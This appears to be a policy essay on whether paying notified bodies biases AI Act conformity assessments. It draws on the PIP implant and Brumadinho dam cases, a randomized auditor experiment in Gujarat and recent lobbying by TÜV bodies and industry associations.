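A certifier paid by its client can still judge that client fairly, but the arrangement gives it a reason not to. In a large experiment in India, auditors reported far more truthfully once the companies they checked no longer chose or paid them. Under the AI Act, the developer chooses and pays the notified body in almost every case that requires one.

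### The objection

If the developer of the stadium camera system needs a notified body, it chooses and pays one. If it expects that certifier to be strict, it can go to a rival. The developer will also need a certifier again for surveillance and renewal, so a strict certifier risks losing years of fees to a lenient one. The developer may also buy training from the same group. TÜV NORD, for example, sells seminars on the AI Act as well as certificates.

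Being paid by the client can bias an audit even if nobody lies. An auditor who wants to keep the client can accept a weak explanation or decide that one more test isn't necessary.

Legal scholars have raised a broader version of this concern about the EU AI Act. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft for leaving important decisions to private standards bodies and most of the checking to developers. In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung doubt that methods from product safety law can protect fundamental rights. The objection about payment extends their criticism to checks by outsiders, who are usually private companies that want to keep the developer as a client.

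### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. In December 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

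TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and gave notice of every visit. During that time it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Mas told police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess the quality system and the design documents, not to test implants.

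Courts disagreed about how far that defence goes. In February 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Court of Cassation quashed that reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in May 2021.

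The case is stronger evidence about the scope of audits than about payment. An auditor on a government salary who followed the same procedure and announced the same visits could also have missed the wrong gel. Payment may still have played a part, because a certifier that depends on its client has little reason to do more than the law requires. But the French finding of negligence doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fees.

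The EU's 2017 medical device rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced. A dishonest AI developer could show the certifier one version of a model and sell another, roughly as PIP did.

### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

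The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which the waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Specialists had recommended at least 1.3. An expert panel hired by Vale's lawyers concluded in December 2019 that the dam did fail through liquefaction, though it had shown no outward signs of distress beforehand.

According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy, Tractebel, refused to declare the dam stable. A TÜV SÜD engineer told police that a Vale manager had pressed him to sign, and that he feared his company would lose the contract. In January 2020 prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people, and a federal court accepted the charges in 2023.

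These are allegations, and TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a civil case in Munich, first heard in September 2021, the company argued that the declarations complied with Brazilian rules and that the operator was responsible for the dam.

If the prosecutors are right, Brumadinho is much better evidence for the payment objection than PIP is, because the assessor had the worrying number and signed anyway. A wider audit would not have prevented that. However, the case differs from an assessment under the AI Act because TÜV SÜD was working under Brazilian mining rules, not as an EU notified body.

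TÜV NORD is a separate company and had no part in either case. We also can't infer from two disasters how often payment distorts a certifier's judgement, since nobody hears about the thousands of assessments after which nothing went wrong. Finding out requires comparing auditors who depend on their clients with auditors who don't.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size.

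In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

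Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, their factories cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors get work and money can affect what they report. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers mostly tested the changes together. The repeat measurements may have caused much of the effect, and a regulator could introduce those without changing the fees.

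### How much of this carries over to AI?

European certifiers have the same incentive, but it may affect their judgments less. Gujarat's audit market worked very badly, and a large accredited certifier in Europe has more to lose from a scandal than a small auditing firm in Gujarat. The reform that removed 80% of false passes in Gujarat might therefore have far fewer to remove among Europe's notified bodies.

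**Repeat checks** would work for some AI systems. A second tester could run the stadium system on a hidden set of faces and compare the error rates with the first tester's. Checking tests for dangerous capabilities in a general-purpose model is harder because the results depend on the tester's skill, so a difference between two testers' results wouldn't show that the first had been lenient.

Random assignment would not achieve much if there were too few certifiers to choose from, such as only DEKRA and BSI. It could also send a system to a certifier that knows little about that kind of AI, unless the authority first sorted certifiers by competence.

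A central pool of fees would be the easiest part to copy. It requires only a public body to collect the money and pay it out, with no new test methods or extra specialists.

### The rules on independence

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The certifier and its assessment staff may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do anything else that conflicts with their independence, particularly consultancy. These rules cover ownership and advice fairly well, but they don't treat the assessment fee as a conflict.

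Training is less clear-cut. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy on those systems but lets them teach generic courses. A public seminar on the AI Act is therefore acceptable, but a session on how one company should fix its procedures would probably count as consultancy. If a related company has given a client such advice, the usual remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. This matters for TÜV NORD because its subsidiary TÜVIT both helps companies work out their position under the Act and offers to test their systems.

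The Act also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier. A developer must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. Neither rule stops a developer from asking around informally before it applies to find out which bodies are strict.

Accreditation authorities provide another check by examining a certifier's procedures and files and watching some of its assessors at work. They are non-profit, and each country has only one, so a certifier has less scope to pick a lenient one. But they supervise the certifier as an organisation, so their checks have the same weakness as any management audit. They don't do the routine, random retesting that the researchers used in Gujarat.

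Liability could give certifiers a financial reason to be strict. Article 31 requires them to carry insurance, but doesn't specify when an injured person can sue them. The Schmitt ruling left that question to national law. In 2020, in another PIP case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body for medical devices can in principle owe damages to patients. It is still unclear whether courts will treat AI certifiers the same way. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but is aimed at manufacturers and sellers.

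An applicant who suspects that a biased system rejected her would also struggle to prove what the certifier should have caught. The PIP patients could show a court that their implants contained the wrong gel, and it still took them more than ten years to get as far as they did.

### The Commission chooses, but the developer pays

For the few systems that fall under Article 75(1e), the European Union has moved partway towards the Gujarat model. The developer applies to the Commission instead of choosing its own certifier. This should weaken the certifier's incentive to please the developer, because the certifier depends on the Commission for its next assignment and can lose its current one.

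The article still requires the developer to pay the costs "directly to the notified body", which is the certifier, and doesn't specify who sets the price. If the developer and the certifier negotiate it, they keep a commercial relationship that the Commission could have prevented by collecting the fee itself. The developer may also be buying other certificates from the same company, and the Commission can't take that business away.

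The amendment doesn't require repeat checks either, but it gives the AI Office the means to carry them out. Under the new Article 75a, the office can order a company to give access to its AI system and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor compliance. It could use these powers to retest a random sample of certified systems. The preamble calls for the office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, subject to the EU's budget.

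### Is a paid outsider better than the developer?

Certifiers mainly reply that self-assessment has a worse conflict of interest. The TÜV-Verband association argued in its recommendations for the final negotiations on the AI Act, *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), that only independent testing can rule out the developer's conflicts of interest. It wanted notified bodies to certify every high-risk system, including the recruitment tools and similar uses that lawmakers left to internal control.

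Independent testing reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't eliminate it. An outside certifier has less reason to be lenient than a developer testing its own system, because the certifier loses only one client if it fails the system, while the developer may lose the whole product. But the developer pays the certifier's fee, which can still influence the certifier's judgment.

A bad certificate can also be worse than none, because buyers who trust it may be less careful than buyers who know that the developer checked its own work. Surgeons and patients trusted PIP's implants partly because they carried a CE marking.

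The European Parliament justified internal assessment of general-purpose models by saying that certifiers lacked the expertise. The TÜV-Verband replied that nobody had comprehensive test tools, because nobody had yet written specific requirements, and that this was a problem for developers as much as for certifiers. It proposed a transition period for writing the standards, followed by third-party tests of the most critical models. The association is right that a shortage of methods doesn't in principle favour self-assessment, but developers still have an advantage because they know their own models far better than any certifier does.

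In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of frontier models before release, by public authorities or by independent testing organisations "in öffentlichem Auftrag" (on public commission). This would meet the payment objection more directly if the state also chose and paid the testers, because the developer would no longer be their client. The association and the TÜV AI.Lab set out their plan in a white paper, which *Frontier-KI*, in the trade magazine *manage it*, summarised in November. They want evaluations during development, before release and in use, with certifiers contributing their knowledge of sectors such as energy and transport.

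### The certifiers' own interest

Mandatory testing would bring the TÜV bodies more work. Dirk Stenkamp, who made the September demand as president of the TÜV-Verband, had announced TÜV NORD's plans for testing language models as its chief executive in 2024. The TÜV companies are also building a business in voluntary certification. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, published by the TÜV-Verband in November 2026, announced that their joint AI certification programme would begin regular operation in 2027. It cites the industry's own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary AI certificates and quality seals important.

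The TÜV-Verband and TÜV Rheinland have been open about their lobbying. In the German lobby register, the TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) lists tests of general-purpose AI among the matters on which the association wanted clear rules. The association sent papers to members of parliament, the chancellery and four ministries in February and March. TÜV Rheinland's entry of the same title, from June 2026, copies the description so closely that it gives the TÜV-Verband's aims instead of the company's own.

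The most contested proposal was the "sector exit", which would take regulated products out of the direct scope of the AI Act and write AI rules into each product law instead. In an open letter of 11 March 2026, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), nine organisations warned that this would produce conflicting standards and timetables, and that the new rules might never arrive. The TÜV-Verband, the TÜV AI.Lab and DEKRA, all from the certification industry, were among the nine. AlgorithmWatch and The Future Society also signed, and the letter is harder to dismiss as self-interested because neither runs a testing business that would gain from the rules.

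TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) supplied evidence for the same position. The lab, whose owners include TÜV NORD, searched 12 areas of EU product law for requirements specific to AI and found them only in machinery. The machinery rules cover some self-evolving and autonomous machines but leave out many ordinary systems that stop learning before they go on sale.

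Anyone can check this finding against the laws, so the lab's commercial interest gives little reason to doubt it. The conclusion that AI in these products would go entirely unregulated is less convincing. As the TÜV AI.Lab acknowledges, medical device law already has general requirements for software design, risk management and performance, and these apply to software containing AI. The industry has also changed its account. In 2023 the TÜV-Verband wrote that some product laws already contained AI-specific requirements and gave the medical device regulation as its example of possible overlap, but according to the lab's analysis, that regulation doesn't mention AI.

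In the end, lawmakers moved only machinery, the one area where the lab had found any AI rules. According to datensicherheit.de's *Trilog-Verhandlungen* (2026), the TÜV-Verband welcomed the deal's longer deadlines, its duty to report AI safety incidents and its ban on sexualised deepfakes, but expected the machinery change to cause legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy.

The analysis may matter again because the European Union has empowered the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. If 11 of the 12 areas have no AI-specific rules, manufacturers will find it hard to show equivalence for requirements such as training data quality.

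### The manufacturers' case

The companies that would pay for more testing have their own interest, and they argue mostly about cost and delay. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) said that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity. It feared that extra AI duties would delay products in sectors where Europe is competitive. BDI wanted AI requirements to move gradually into every product law, and opposed any exceptions to the internal control procedure.

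The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE made a similar case in *AI omnibus* (2026), arguing that certifiers working under product laws aren't automatically equipped, or willing, to seek a second designation for AI. It also noted that the Commission itself had proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices out of the Act's direct scope. After the May deal, the German digital association Bitkom praised lawmakers in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) for avoiding duplicate tests and paperwork, but wanted them to go further. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that consumer advocates feared weaker protection.

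The concern about capacity is serious, and Team-NB's warnings support it. But it is more a reason to phase in outside testing, or to reserve it for the riskiest systems, than to trust developers' own checks. Moving the rules into product laws wouldn't create more specialists, since many of the same certifiers would still do the work.

The two industries also disagree about access. DIGITALEUROPE wants lawmakers to remove provisions on access to source code where they add burden without improving safety. The TÜV-Verband said in 2023 that notified bodies usually need comprehensive access to source code and training or validation data. The certifiers have the better case here, because an assessor that sees only what the client chooses to show can be misled regardless of how it is paid.
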